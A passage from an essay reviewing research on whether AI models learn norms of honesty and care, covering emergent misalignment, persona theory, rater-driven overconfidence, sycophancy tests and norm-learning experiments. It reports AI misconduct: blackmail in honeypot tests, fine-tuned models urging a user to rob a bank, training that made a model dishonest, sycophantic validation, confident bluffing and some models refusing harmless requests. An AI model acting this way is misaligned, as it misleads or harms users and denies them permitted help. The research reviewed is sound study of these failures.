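The larger limitation is the kind of text these models learned from. Developers commissioned it to teach a lesson, and it spelled out both the norm and the reasons for it. A community's own records seldom do this. The notes in a care home, for example, rarely explain why staff knock before entering. Nobody in these experiments tried to teach a model the customs of a particular place from its existing documents. The norm against blackmail is also extremely general. The results are therefore strong evidence against the causal claim for general norms that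 somebody can write down, but much weaker evidence against it for local norms. The cheese experiment does suggest that models can learn quite arbitrary preferences from text once somebody has written them down.

The experiments also mostly test whether a model refrains from harm. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, told Axios that telling somebody a hard truth without being harsh is "a way of exemplifying care for the person" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). A model could pass every honeypot and still never do this.

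### Bad advice and old bird names

Training text can also change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. They wrote questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and prepared correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each field. Copies of GPT-4o trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment. One copy trained on wrong advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob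 a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become broadly misaligned.

This seems encouraging for training on accurate data. Training on about 200 harmless examples was also enough to undo the damage in a model that had learned from insecure code. The effect was weaker with human-written text. Wang and colleagues found that such text caused broad misalignment only if the training left the model slightly incoherent or the model was slightly misaligned to begin with.

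In the bird-name experiment, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and its answers to other questions began to read as if they had been written in the nineteenth century. One answer, for example, gave the number of US states as 38, which was last true in 1889. The old names were not mistakes when naturalists first used them, and a list of them could accurately record what people once called birds.

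*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation for both results. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge range of characters because it has to predict what each would write next. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, and each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Someone who inserts security flaws into another person's code is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be writing in an earlier era, so the model adopts the rest of the character along with the detail it was trained on.

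If this is right, the same answer should have a different effect when it is evidence of a different character, and researchers have found that it does. When they change the users' requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same flawed code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because somebody who writes insecure code on request may just be following instructions.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that this kind of explanation is too easy to make up after the fact. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so the theory could also have explained the model staying harmless. A defender of the theory replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and that nobody would have expected old bird names to suggest a modern speaker. The critic disputed the first point and largely conceded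 the second. The objection weakens emergent misalignment as evidence for the theory, but the bird-name result is much harder to dismiss.

Other work supports parts of the theory. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the patterns of internal activity that drive emergent misalignment and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found many stories about villains and domination. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models to be evil, to be sycophantic or to make things up confidently in a single subject. All three traits carried over to other subjects, and sycophancy and confident invention carried over more strongly than evil. A model that learns to bluff about car repairs may therefore also bluff about medicine, so norms of knowing seem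 to spread or fail together.

These results imply that checking facts is worthwhile, because wrong answers can do harm well beyond their subject. But a model learns more from a text than the facts it states. Suppose a care home trains a system on notes from the 1970s that record every drink correctly but describe frightened residents as "difficult". The system might pick up that attitude, which the community has since given up, and checking the recorded amounts would not reveal this.

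Even reading the training data carefully may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to read from 64 sets of training examples and predict which behaviour each would bring out in a model. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so most ordinary data is presumably easier to judge. But developers also run into such effects by accident. Ye and colleagues mention a set of examples for teaching business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out to make the model more dishonest.

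Testing a trained model predicts its behavior better than reading its training data does, but it also has limits. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often models showed a trained character in the subject they were trained on and in other subjects. The relationship between the two rates was similar across five models, so the first gives a reasonable forecast of the second. The effect of training depends on the model's starting point, however. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave identical training on insecure code to copies of a model from different points in its pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

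### Learning generosity by watching

In all these experiments, models learned from text. Nigini Oliveira, Jasmine Li and colleagues at the University of Washington instead had AI systems learn from what people did. Their study, published in PLOS One in December 2025, is about altruism, so it is also more relevant to care than the honeypots are.

The researchers recruited 190 white and 110 Latino adults to play a version of Overcooked, a video game about making and delivering onion soup. Each participant could see a second kitchen, where another player had further to walk. That player, which was really a program, asked for help. Participants could give away onions, but would then deliver less soup.

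One AI system learned from the white participants and another from the Latino participants, using inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers the goal that would explain people's conduct, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and finds conduct that achieves it. Suppose a player gives up an onion when she would lose 1 point and the other player would gain 3, but refuses when he would gain only 2. She behaves as if one of his points were worth between a third and a half of one of hers. A system that has inferred this value can use it in situations she never faced.

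On average, the Latino participants gave more help than the white participants, and the system that learned from the Latino participants gave away more onions. The researchers then had both systems choose whether to donate some of their money to somebody in need. That system was again more generous, although its training data included no examples of people donating money.

The systems clearly acted on something they had learned by observation alone. Nobody responded to their conduct while they learned, and they went beyond copying what they had seen. It is less clear that they learned a norm, because the participants were not holding each other to a standard of generosity, and nobody objected when a player kept her onions. The systems learned how much people in each group tended to give, which is closer to the log of drinks rounds than to the standard that staff expect of one another.

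The study is also a small demonstration, with two groups and a single value. A difference between the averages of 190 people and 110 people in one game is weak evidence of how either culture cares for its members. Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, thinks the method would scale up with more data, but according to the university's account of the study, nobody yet knows how well it would work with more groups, harder problems or conflicting values.

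Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, compares the systems to children, who pick up values by watching the people around them. The comparison leaves out the last phase of care. The program in the second kitchen requested onions, so it was easy to know what would help. But Mr Hughes left his tea and said nothing about the corridor, so a system that had learned exactly how generous Beth was would have brought him more tea.

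### What human ratings reward

Post-training on human ratings brings people back in, since they respond to what the model itself wrote. One might expect this to strengthen norms of knowing. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that it does the opposite:

1. Raters tend to prefer fluent, complete and confident answers to answers that admit uncertainty.
2. Training rewards the model for whatever raters prefer.
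3. The rewards do not depend on whether the model had grounds for its confidence.
4. So the model learns to sound as if it knows, whether or not it does.

DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar must keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it and wants only to make an impression. On this account, the "polite liar" is a polite bullshitter. In one of DeVilling's examples, from 2024, a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo. It gives an exact time and admits that it has no clock only when the user asks whether it is sure.

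A simplified calculation shows how ratings can weaken calibration. Suppose a model has conflicting evidence about when a care home opened, and answers 1962 in 60% of attempts and 1963 in the other 40%. If 1962 is right in 60% of cases like this, the model is well calibrated. Raters are unsure too, and prefer 1962 in 60% of comparisons. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the model's odds between two answers by the raters' odds raised to some power, which is higher the harder the developer optimises. If the power is 5, then:

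new odds = 1.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 11.4

The model now answers 1962 about 92% of the time, although it has learned nothing more about the home.

The same arithmetic applies to admissions of doubt. If raters prefer an unhedged answer to a hedged one 70% of the time, a model that hedged half its answers before training would hedge between 1% and 2% of them afterwards. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce nearly uniform behaviour in the model. Real training is messier, and developers can limit the effect by optimising less or by rewarding honesty separately.

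Measurements are consistent with ratings making models overconfident, but they don't isolate that effect. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse in post-training. The four leading models from 2025 that Kalai and colleagues tested still guessed far too often when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. But models like these go through many kinds of post-training, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage guessing. Ratings are therefore probably one of several causes of overconfidence.

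Even a well-calibrated model could break the norm of saying when one is unsure, because that norm applies to what a speaker tells other people. DeVilling describes a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. But if it writes "The answer is X" every time, its readers can't tell that they should double-check.

DeVilling goes too far in calling this indifference to truth a structural consequence of human ratings. Raters mark down errors they notice, so truth affects the ratings wherever they can check it. DeVilling also suggests training raters to penalise claims without grounds, which would make little sense if the problem lay in using ratings at all. The evidence for the first premise is also thin. In one study DeVilling cites, evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to doctors' answers, but nobody had separately checked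 which were accurate, so the study cannot show that the evaluators were rewarding falsehoods. The argument is best read as a warning about raters who cannot check what they are rating.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar weakness in judgments of conduct. They tried choosing examples for the honeypot training with the model that predicts raters' choices in Anthropic's training on human feedback. These examples worked even less well than the ones that had reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They think the model was poor at judging how an AI system should behave in such situations. A written constitution that gave reasons was a better guide.

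Raters impose something like sanctions, but they may not amount to a community. Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a drinks chart. One reads "Mr Hughes drank well today." The other reads "The chart shows 600 ml, but nobody filled it in before noon." The rater may well choose the first, which is shorter and more reassuring, but a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs the second. If the first turns out to be wrong, the nurse will remember and want to know who wrote it, while the rater will never find out.

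Unlike members of a community, raters also have little chance to settle what the standard should be. Two nurses who disagree about what belongs in a summary can argue about it at handover and agree on a rule. When two raters disagree, the training program usually treats their choices as noisy measurements of a single preference and produces a compromise that neither of them proposed.

This results from how developers usually collect ratings, which they could change. A care home could ask its nurses to rate each summary a week later, when they know whether it misled them, and to write down their reasons. It could also let them see and dispute each other's ratings, and keep collecting ratings for as long as the system was in use.

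## Tests of trained models

Researchers have tested trained models on many norms of knowledge and care. These tests examine a model's habits rather than how it learned them, and a care home deciding whether to let a chatbot write its notes may only mind whether those habits are good. In many of the tests, the model judges what someone else should say or do, which measures whether it can describe a norm. Others measure how it writes or how it treats the person it is talking to, which comes closer to testing whether it acts on a norm. None of them tests whether anyone can hold the model to its answer afterwards.

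### Recognising reasons

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives one of the most favourable assessments in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and that this idea would have been fanciful as recently as early 2022.

Lazar tests for "normative competence", which he defines as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Hadfield uses the term much more narrowly, to cover only learning from a group's sanctions. A model could reason very well about the ethics of grief and still recommend Edna's chair to a visitor. A carer who got away with false entries might be competent in Hadfield's sense but not in Lazar's.

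Lazar divides the kind of competence he describes into an analytical part, knowing which actions the reasons support, and a practical part, being disposed to take them. These correspond roughly to describing a norm and acting on it. He says his group has mostly studied the analytical part so far.

In a first experiment in 2025, models and people wrote moral analyses of twelve short cases. Judges who didn't know who had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as the people's. Adding irrelevant detail to the cases worsened the models' analyses more than the people's. The same researchers later built a set of 1,000 cases, in which the models identified much the same morally relevant features whether or not the text contained distractions.

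Lazar also disputes a result less favorable to the models. Researchers at New York University and Scale AI had philosophers write marking criteria for a large set of dilemmas, and the best models met only 60–70% of the criteria by weight. But the philosophers were asked to write criteria, while the models were asked for an analysis, so there was no philosopher's score to compare with the models' scores. When Lazar's group gave models the philosophers' instructions, their scores rose to as high as 89%. Clarifying some ambiguous criteria also raised the models' original scores.

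This is good evidence that models can describe what matters in a case that somebody has written down. But as Lazar points out, anyone who has summarised a situation in under 500 words has already done most of the noticing. Once a note mentions Mr Hughes's full cups and the long corridor, the hardest part of Beth's work is already done. Lazar's group has annotated 190 video clips to get closer to what a person on the spot would see, but he makes no definite claims yet about how well models reason from video.

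### What a speaker may assert

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves may be true, since it often rains without people knowing. The usual explanation is that asserting something implies that you believe it, so the speaker denies in the second half what she implied in the first. The sentence is therefore a test of whether a model has learned what assertion requires of a speaker.

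Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5. They wrote 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed" and asked the models whether a woman called Robin made sense if she said one and added "but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences generally did not make the models accept them more often.

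The models also responded to what Robin was doing. If a teacher had asked her to read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, she was no longer vouching for that half. In that case, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned step by step first. Acceptance of a similar sentence that wasn't on the worksheet changed far less.

Zheng and colleagues then looked at which norm the models' answers implied. One candidate is that people should assert only what they believe, and another is that they should assert only what their evidence supports. Suppose a carer watched Mr Hughes finish his tea but still believes he tipped it into a plant pot. The first norm allows her to write that he didn't drink it, while the second allows her to write that he did and to add that she doesn't quite believe it. In cases like this, nearly all the models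 expected that Robin might say what she believed, against her evidence. The belief norm best fitted the answers of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models, while both norms fitted the K2 models' answers about equally well when those models reasoned first.

The belief norm is wrong for a drinks chart, because the nurse wants to know what the carer saw. But the researchers asked how likely Robin was to say each sentence, and people with stubborn feelings do tend to say what they feel. The models' answers may have been correct predictions of what she would say rather than judgments about what she should say.

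The last part of the study reversed the question by giving the models the odd sentence and having them rate which situations Robin might be in. A model that inferred this from its own judgments about speakers would rule out every situation in which it judged that she would never say the sentence. When they reasoned first, the models in each family kept between 27% and 58% of those situations as possibilities. Their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a rule they had already learned. When the question gave no context, the models went straight from the rule to rejecting the sentence in about 70% of the samples, and the Qwen and Haiku models usually named Moore. In a case where the context made the sentence acceptable, Haiku still rejected it on these grounds in about half the samples.

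Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. That may be right, but they didn't ask people the two sets of questions, and people's answers might not match either. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The tests cover only describing a norm, so a model's verdict on Robin doesn't show whether the model itself claims only what it has grounds for.

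### What a user believes

A second test concerns a simpler skill, distinguishing what somebody believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) gave models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. A later version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% when X was true to 14.4% when it was false.

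This is closer to a test of conduct, because the model has to represent a user's view to that user, though it only chooses among set answers.

A retest suggests that the models were mostly answering a different question. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested 18 wordings on ten open models and measured the percentage-point gap between accuracy on true statements and accuracy on false ones.

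| What the user said about X | Gap between true and false X |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that X" | 50 |
| "I am certain that X" | 49 |
| "I believe that X" | 28 |
| "I seriously doubt that X" | −14 |

The reversal in the last row makes sense if the models were checking whether X was true. A model that does this is more likely to confirm that someone doubts X when X is false than when it is true. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of answers explicitly checked whether X was true. When X was false, the answers that did so were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

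For the ordinary belief verbs, the models gave the right answer for 48% of false beliefs. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised this to 81%, and adding one to check them lowered it to 37%. Nguyen and Salim therefore describe the failure as confusion about the task rather than a missing ability. They didn't test the leading closed models, and they asked only single questions with no surrounding conversation.

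The confusion is between two norms of knowing, correcting errors and faithfully reporting what somebody thinks. Suppose Mr Hughes says he believes his wife is coming at four, but she died six years ago. A system taking notes for the nurse should record that he believes it, because the nurse needs to know that he is confused. If it leaves the remark out, or writes only that his wife is dead, the notes will be accurate but the nurse won't learn of his confusion from them. The home could fix this by adding a line to the system's instructions, but somebody would have to think of it first, and Nguyen and Salim warn that the same line could suppress corrections that people need.

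### Wording and grounds

The belief tests gave models their answers to choose from. Bakhshi instead examined how models write when they argue a case, which is a test of conduct. His comparison of texts by models and people, which found more performed hesitation in the models' writing, also combined several counts into a single score for the gap between a text's rhetoric and its grounds:

score = (rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hesitation per sentence) ÷ (1 + genuine markers per sentence)

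Rhetorical devices include rhetorical questions and runs of three parallel phrases. Genuine markers are words that tie a claim to some evidence or a definite degree of likelihood, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". The models' texts averaged 0.017, compared with 0.009 for experts' texts and 0.012 for other people's. The models used about seven runs of three per text, nearly twice as many as the experts, but fewer than half as many rhetorical questions as the experts. They left the matter open at the end of 24% of their texts, compared with about 3% for the experts.

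The score is less informative about overconfidence than it appears. It multiplies rhetoric by performed hesitation, so a text with no performed hesitation scores zero, however much it overclaims. A chatbot that wrote "The answer is X" fifty times, like the one in DeVilling's example, would get a perfect result. Genuine markers hardly affect the score either. Experts used 0.283 per sentence and models used 0.242, which changes the denominator by only about 3%. Nearly all the difference between the groups therefore comes from rhetoric and performed hesitation.

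Nobody checked whether the evidence supported the claims in these texts, and a language model did the marking without a full check against human markers. The study is still decent evidence that models have a recognisable style, in which hedges often don't make clear what is uncertain. The guessing experiments by Kalai and colleagues are better evidence that models make claims they lack grounds for.

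### Compassionate replies

Tests of care often begin with a person describing an experience. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht had 556 people compare replies to such descriptions across four experiments. Participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than those from selected members of the public and those from trained crisis responders. They still rated the AI replies higher when they knew who had written each one.

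*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by an AI system. Participants who were told that a person had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and was weaker for those that only showed understanding.

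The two results are compatible because a label can lower a reply's rating without eliminating its lead. Participants in the first study also judged replies to somebody else, while those in the second judged replies to themselves, and a person in distress has more reason to care whether a real person is replying.

Both studies test a model's behavior, but they cover only a small part of care. The person has already noticed the need and put it into words, and the exchange ends with the reply, so nobody checks later how the person is doing. The label effect fits Earp and colleagues' suggestion that attention from a machine may mean less to people. It could equally reflect a general distrust of AI, so it is weak support for the view that care requires a carer with something at stake.

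### Siding with the user

A reply can also seem compassionate because it tells the user that he was right. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy, and human ratings during training may encourage it. They often measure it with posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares models' responses with these votes. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases where the consensus was that the writer was at fault.

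This matters for care because such agreement makes people less willing to repair a conflict, according to earlier experiments cited in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026). For example, a man who has shouted at his sister is less likely to call her if he is told that his anger was understandable.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They sent each one 1,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed. Another model checked whether the replies validated the writer, softened the criticism or accepted the writer's account without question. They also used 1,000 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often a model found neither writer at fault.

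They ran every test twice, through the consumer apps that most people use and through the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. The apps were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme comparison, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high in the app. With that odds ratio, if 30% of replies through the programming interface were sycophantic, about 76% of replies in the app would be. But DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and in only 43% through its app.

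The difference may come from instructions and other layers that companies add to their apps. Whatever the cause, how a system acts on a norm depends on the whole product. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on programming interfaces, so a home that read only the published tests could easily be misled.

This is the most convincing of the measures, because a model that clears both sides of a dispute looks inconsistent whether or not Reddit is right. But it is not decisive. In one version of one pair, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A reasonable person might think that neither had done anything terrible, but the models had to answer with one of two verdicts.

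The other measures depend more on Reddit's users. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* acknowledges that these users' norms do not represent all populations or cultures, and it leaves open which human judgements an assistant should match. The definition of sycophancy also affects which model looks worst. Klem and Peters mention that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic in a test of social sycophancy.

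Models can defer to institutions as well as to users. Lazar and two colleagues collected requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody. An example would be a care home's rule that a resident may not close his own bedroom door. They mixed in requests that a model would be right to refuse. The GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, and Grok helped with most of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though still imperfectly. Following a community's norms includes recognising when a rule has no authority over anyone. The test measures whether models act on that distinction, and it counts refusing both kinds of request as a failure, which a test of obedience would reward.

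### What lies behind the answers

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, looked inside three models, whereas the tests above look at what models write. They argue that honesty is well established in these models because developers trained for it, but that the ideas civic life depends on are not. They name role, responsibility, relationship and purpose as four of these ideas. On their scale, one model scored 0.707 for honesty and −0.047 for civic role.

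The method has three steps:

1. They took 100 everyday scenes, such as a neighbour who has just lost a spouse, and gave each to the model twice. In one version, the model had to pretend to be a "communal" person responding to the scene, and in the other an "independent" person.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity both times and found the direction in which the pairs differed most. This gives a line with "independent" at 0 and "communal" at 1.
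3. They gave the model 35 other situations without either word, and measured where its activity fell on the line.

A score of −0.047 means the model's activity fell just beyond the "independent" end. The researchers used one word for each of the other three ideas, again contrasting it with "independent". For honesty, they reused contrasting prompts from earlier work.

| Idea and the word that stood for it | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
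|---|---|---|---|
| Role ("communal") | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Purpose ("collaborative") | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Responsibility ("obligated") | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship ("accountable") | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| Honesty | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

The scores show which of two ideas a model's activity is closer to when nobody has mentioned either, not how well the model represents each idea. The models told the two versions of a scene apart in all 20 held-out pairs, which would be very unlikely if they didn't represent the difference. A low score therefore means that a model's activity is closer to independence than to civic role, not that the model has no representation of civic role.

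The comparison with honesty is also lopsided, because few people would defend dishonesty, while independence is a respectable way to respond to a neighbour. A fairer comparison might set honesty against another value, such as tact, and honesty could then score much lower.

"Communal" also doesn't capture what most people mean by a role. A nurse has a role because of her duties and what she may decide, and she can perform it without being especially communal. The researchers deliberately kept workplaces and institutions out of the scenes, so they never tested whether a model distinguishes a nurse's duties from a visitor's. In a related comparison, Llama 2 leaned towards a "professional" response over a "civic" one, which might just as well suggest that it pays attention to roles.

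"Accountable" scored higher than honesty in Llama 2, although it is the closest of the four words in meaning to "answerable". That undermines the argument that honesty stands out because developers trained for it and ignored the rest. Ceresa and Ceresa also checked some alternative words. Replacing "communal" with "embedded" gave almost the same result when the opposite was "individual", so the tilt towards independence in these three models seems real. But the models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured representations, not behaviour. The study did not test whether the models could describe a norm or act on one.

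Researchers can also test for a stable set of values without examining a model's internals. Lazar and two colleagues built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that differed only in the amount of something good or bad. A ladder might run from curing one patient to curing a thousand. The models chose repeatedly between each version and 30 unrelated statements. If a model values curing people, it should choose versions with more cures more often. A base model scored 10% for this kind of consistency, and the best post-trained models scored between 70% and 80%.

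Post-training evidently makes a model's stated preferences much more consistent, though, as Lazar stresses, the test is little evidence of what the model would do in practice. The models were more consistent on subjects close to their post-training than on others. He suspects they may fall back on the base model's jumble of characters when a question is far from anything developers trained them on, but his group hasn't tested this yet. If he is right, a model that behaves well in tests about blackmail or medical ethics could still be erratic on the small, local questions that come up during a work shift.

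## Experiments in which a model joins a community

A model that has read about care homes in general won't have read the unwritten rules of the home where it is about to work. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models can pick up such rules after they arrive. Wynn and colleagues, in *Reading the Room*, had a model join a discussion group, while Li and colleagues, in *NormGym*, had one join the customers of a simulated café. Hadfield belongs to both teams. Both teams invented silly rules for their communities so that a model could not succeed by recalling norms from its training text.

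### A group that stops answering

In the discussion group, three models work on difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Each first answers alone, then has three more rounds to read the others' reasoning and revise its answer. Two of them are copies of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They are given a rule about how messages must be written, and they always follow it. The newcomer, Google's Gemma 3 4B, isn't given the rule. Wynn and colleagues used 48 rules, such as putting a check mark somewhere in the message, starting with the made-up word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" instead of "and".

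If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the other two share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer get more questions right. If the message breaks the rule, they reply "No response." This reply doesn't reveal which rule the newcomer broke, or even that there is one. In each run of 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches the others at first and takes part more often as the run goes on.

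In the simplest version, the newcomer had a record of its last ten discussions, including its own messages and the replies. It seldom followed the rule, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%, well below its accuracy when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also mostly failed to follow the rules when it relied on memory alone.

But this newcomer was told to find constructive ways of restarting the conversation if the others were unwilling to engage, not to look for a rule. A person with the same instructions might try being friendlier or explaining her answer better long before adding a check mark.

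Wynn and colleagues then built four "normative modules", each a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it.

| Module | What it learned from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | The other agents' messages | Edited the newcomer's message to match them, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | The other agents' messages | Wrote down the rule in a sentence or two, then applied it |
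| Contrastive | The other agents' messages, and newcomer messages that had met with "No response." | Looked for the difference, wrote down a rule, then applied it |
| Theory of Mind | The other agents' messages and the newcomer's | Guessed what each agent believed the rule to be, then applied its best guess |

The modules generally helped a lot, but how much depended heavily on which model did the editing. With Infer + Edit, newcomers followed the rule 63% of the time when the editor was Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, but only 12% of the time with GPT-5-nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

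Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because the modules also had hints that the memory-only newcomer lacked. The Infer + Edit prompt states that some agents follow a rule and give unhelpful replies to anyone who doesn't. The Theory of Mind prompt even mentions that the rule concerns things like symbols and formatting. A fairer test would have given the memory-only newcomer the same hints.

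Direct Edit was the most successful module, with an average of about 61%. It used only examples of the other agents' messages, and no information about how the group had responded to the newcomer, including any sanctions. This is close to learning from a fixed record.

Newcomers may sometimes have learned a rule but failed to carry it out. They followed rules that needed one small change, such as adding a symbol, about 60% of the time, but followed rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. A model could work out that "true" must appear exactly twice and then miscount. Miscounting can't explain every odd result, though. When Qwen3 8B did the editing with Direct Edit, newcomers followed the rule about starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed an otherwise identical rule about "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. A model that was generally good at spotting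 rules would presumably have spotted both.

### Copying habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues next gave the established agents habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the agents also used stars, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". A newcomer that could tell the rule from the habits would have adopted only the lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module treated all four as required in every message. In another run, the rule was to include a star, and the Contrastive module missed it and selected "velmish" instead.

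Newcomers that followed the rule better generally copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. They copied the habits somewhat less when the module attended to sanctions.

The gap between the two rates is partly due to how they were counted. The researchers recorded copying if the newcomer adopted any of the habits, but there was only one rule to follow. Direct Edit was also following its prompt, which was to make each message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts. And copying everything is reasonable as long as it has no downside. A new care worker who sees her colleagues knock twice, pause and then call out "good morning" loses little by doing all three until she finds out which of them matters.

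To see whether models would become more selective, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet and setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and the modules about the limit. A newcomer that could tell the rule from the habits would have dropped the sonnet and kept following the rule, but accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, previously the best editor, both fell by more than half.

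Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying despite the drawbacks. This is plausible, but for this test they report accuracy and rule-following, not how many sonnets the newcomers wrote. Habits that made messages longer might also have hidden the rule, since a lightning bolt is easy to miss in a message that begins with fourteen lines of verse.

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also copy pointless actions. If an adult taps a box with a feather before opening it, many children will tap the box too, apparently because they assume that is how it's supposed to be done. Psychologists call this over-imitation. But children are selective. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and others, which found that preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a material cost.

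The comparison is suggestive, but Wynn and colleagues did not give children and models the same task. A child who skips the tapping can still see that the box opens. In the discussion group, any part of the newcomer's message might have been needed to get a reply, so the newcomer risked losing access whenever it left something out. It could have reduced this risk by checking which features appeared in every message from the established agents. The models' failure to do so is better evidence of poor judgement than the copying itself.

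### A café with hidden rules

The café in Li and colleagues' experiment is a grid of squares. On each turn, the newcomer moves one square or waits. It has an errand, such as going to the counter and then leaving by a particular door, and five to nine simulated customers have their own errands. All of them are subject to one of 50 hidden norms.

When a customer breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears beside that customer for one turn. The newcomer loses 20 points for breaking the norm and gains 10 for reaching a goal. One of the simulated customers doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can see that customer's penalties.

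The newcomer spends 200 turns in the café. Unlike the memory-only newcomer in the discussion group, it has the explicit task of working out a norm, and it writes down its best guess after every turn. The researchers then freeze the final guess and test the newcomer on three more visits to the café and three to a new place with the same norm, such as a library or a pharmacy. They arrange each visit so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A visit counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes its errand without breaching the norm.

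| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Procedure | Customers may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | The queue at the counter must zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | Each group of customers must use a different door | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
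| All 50 norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

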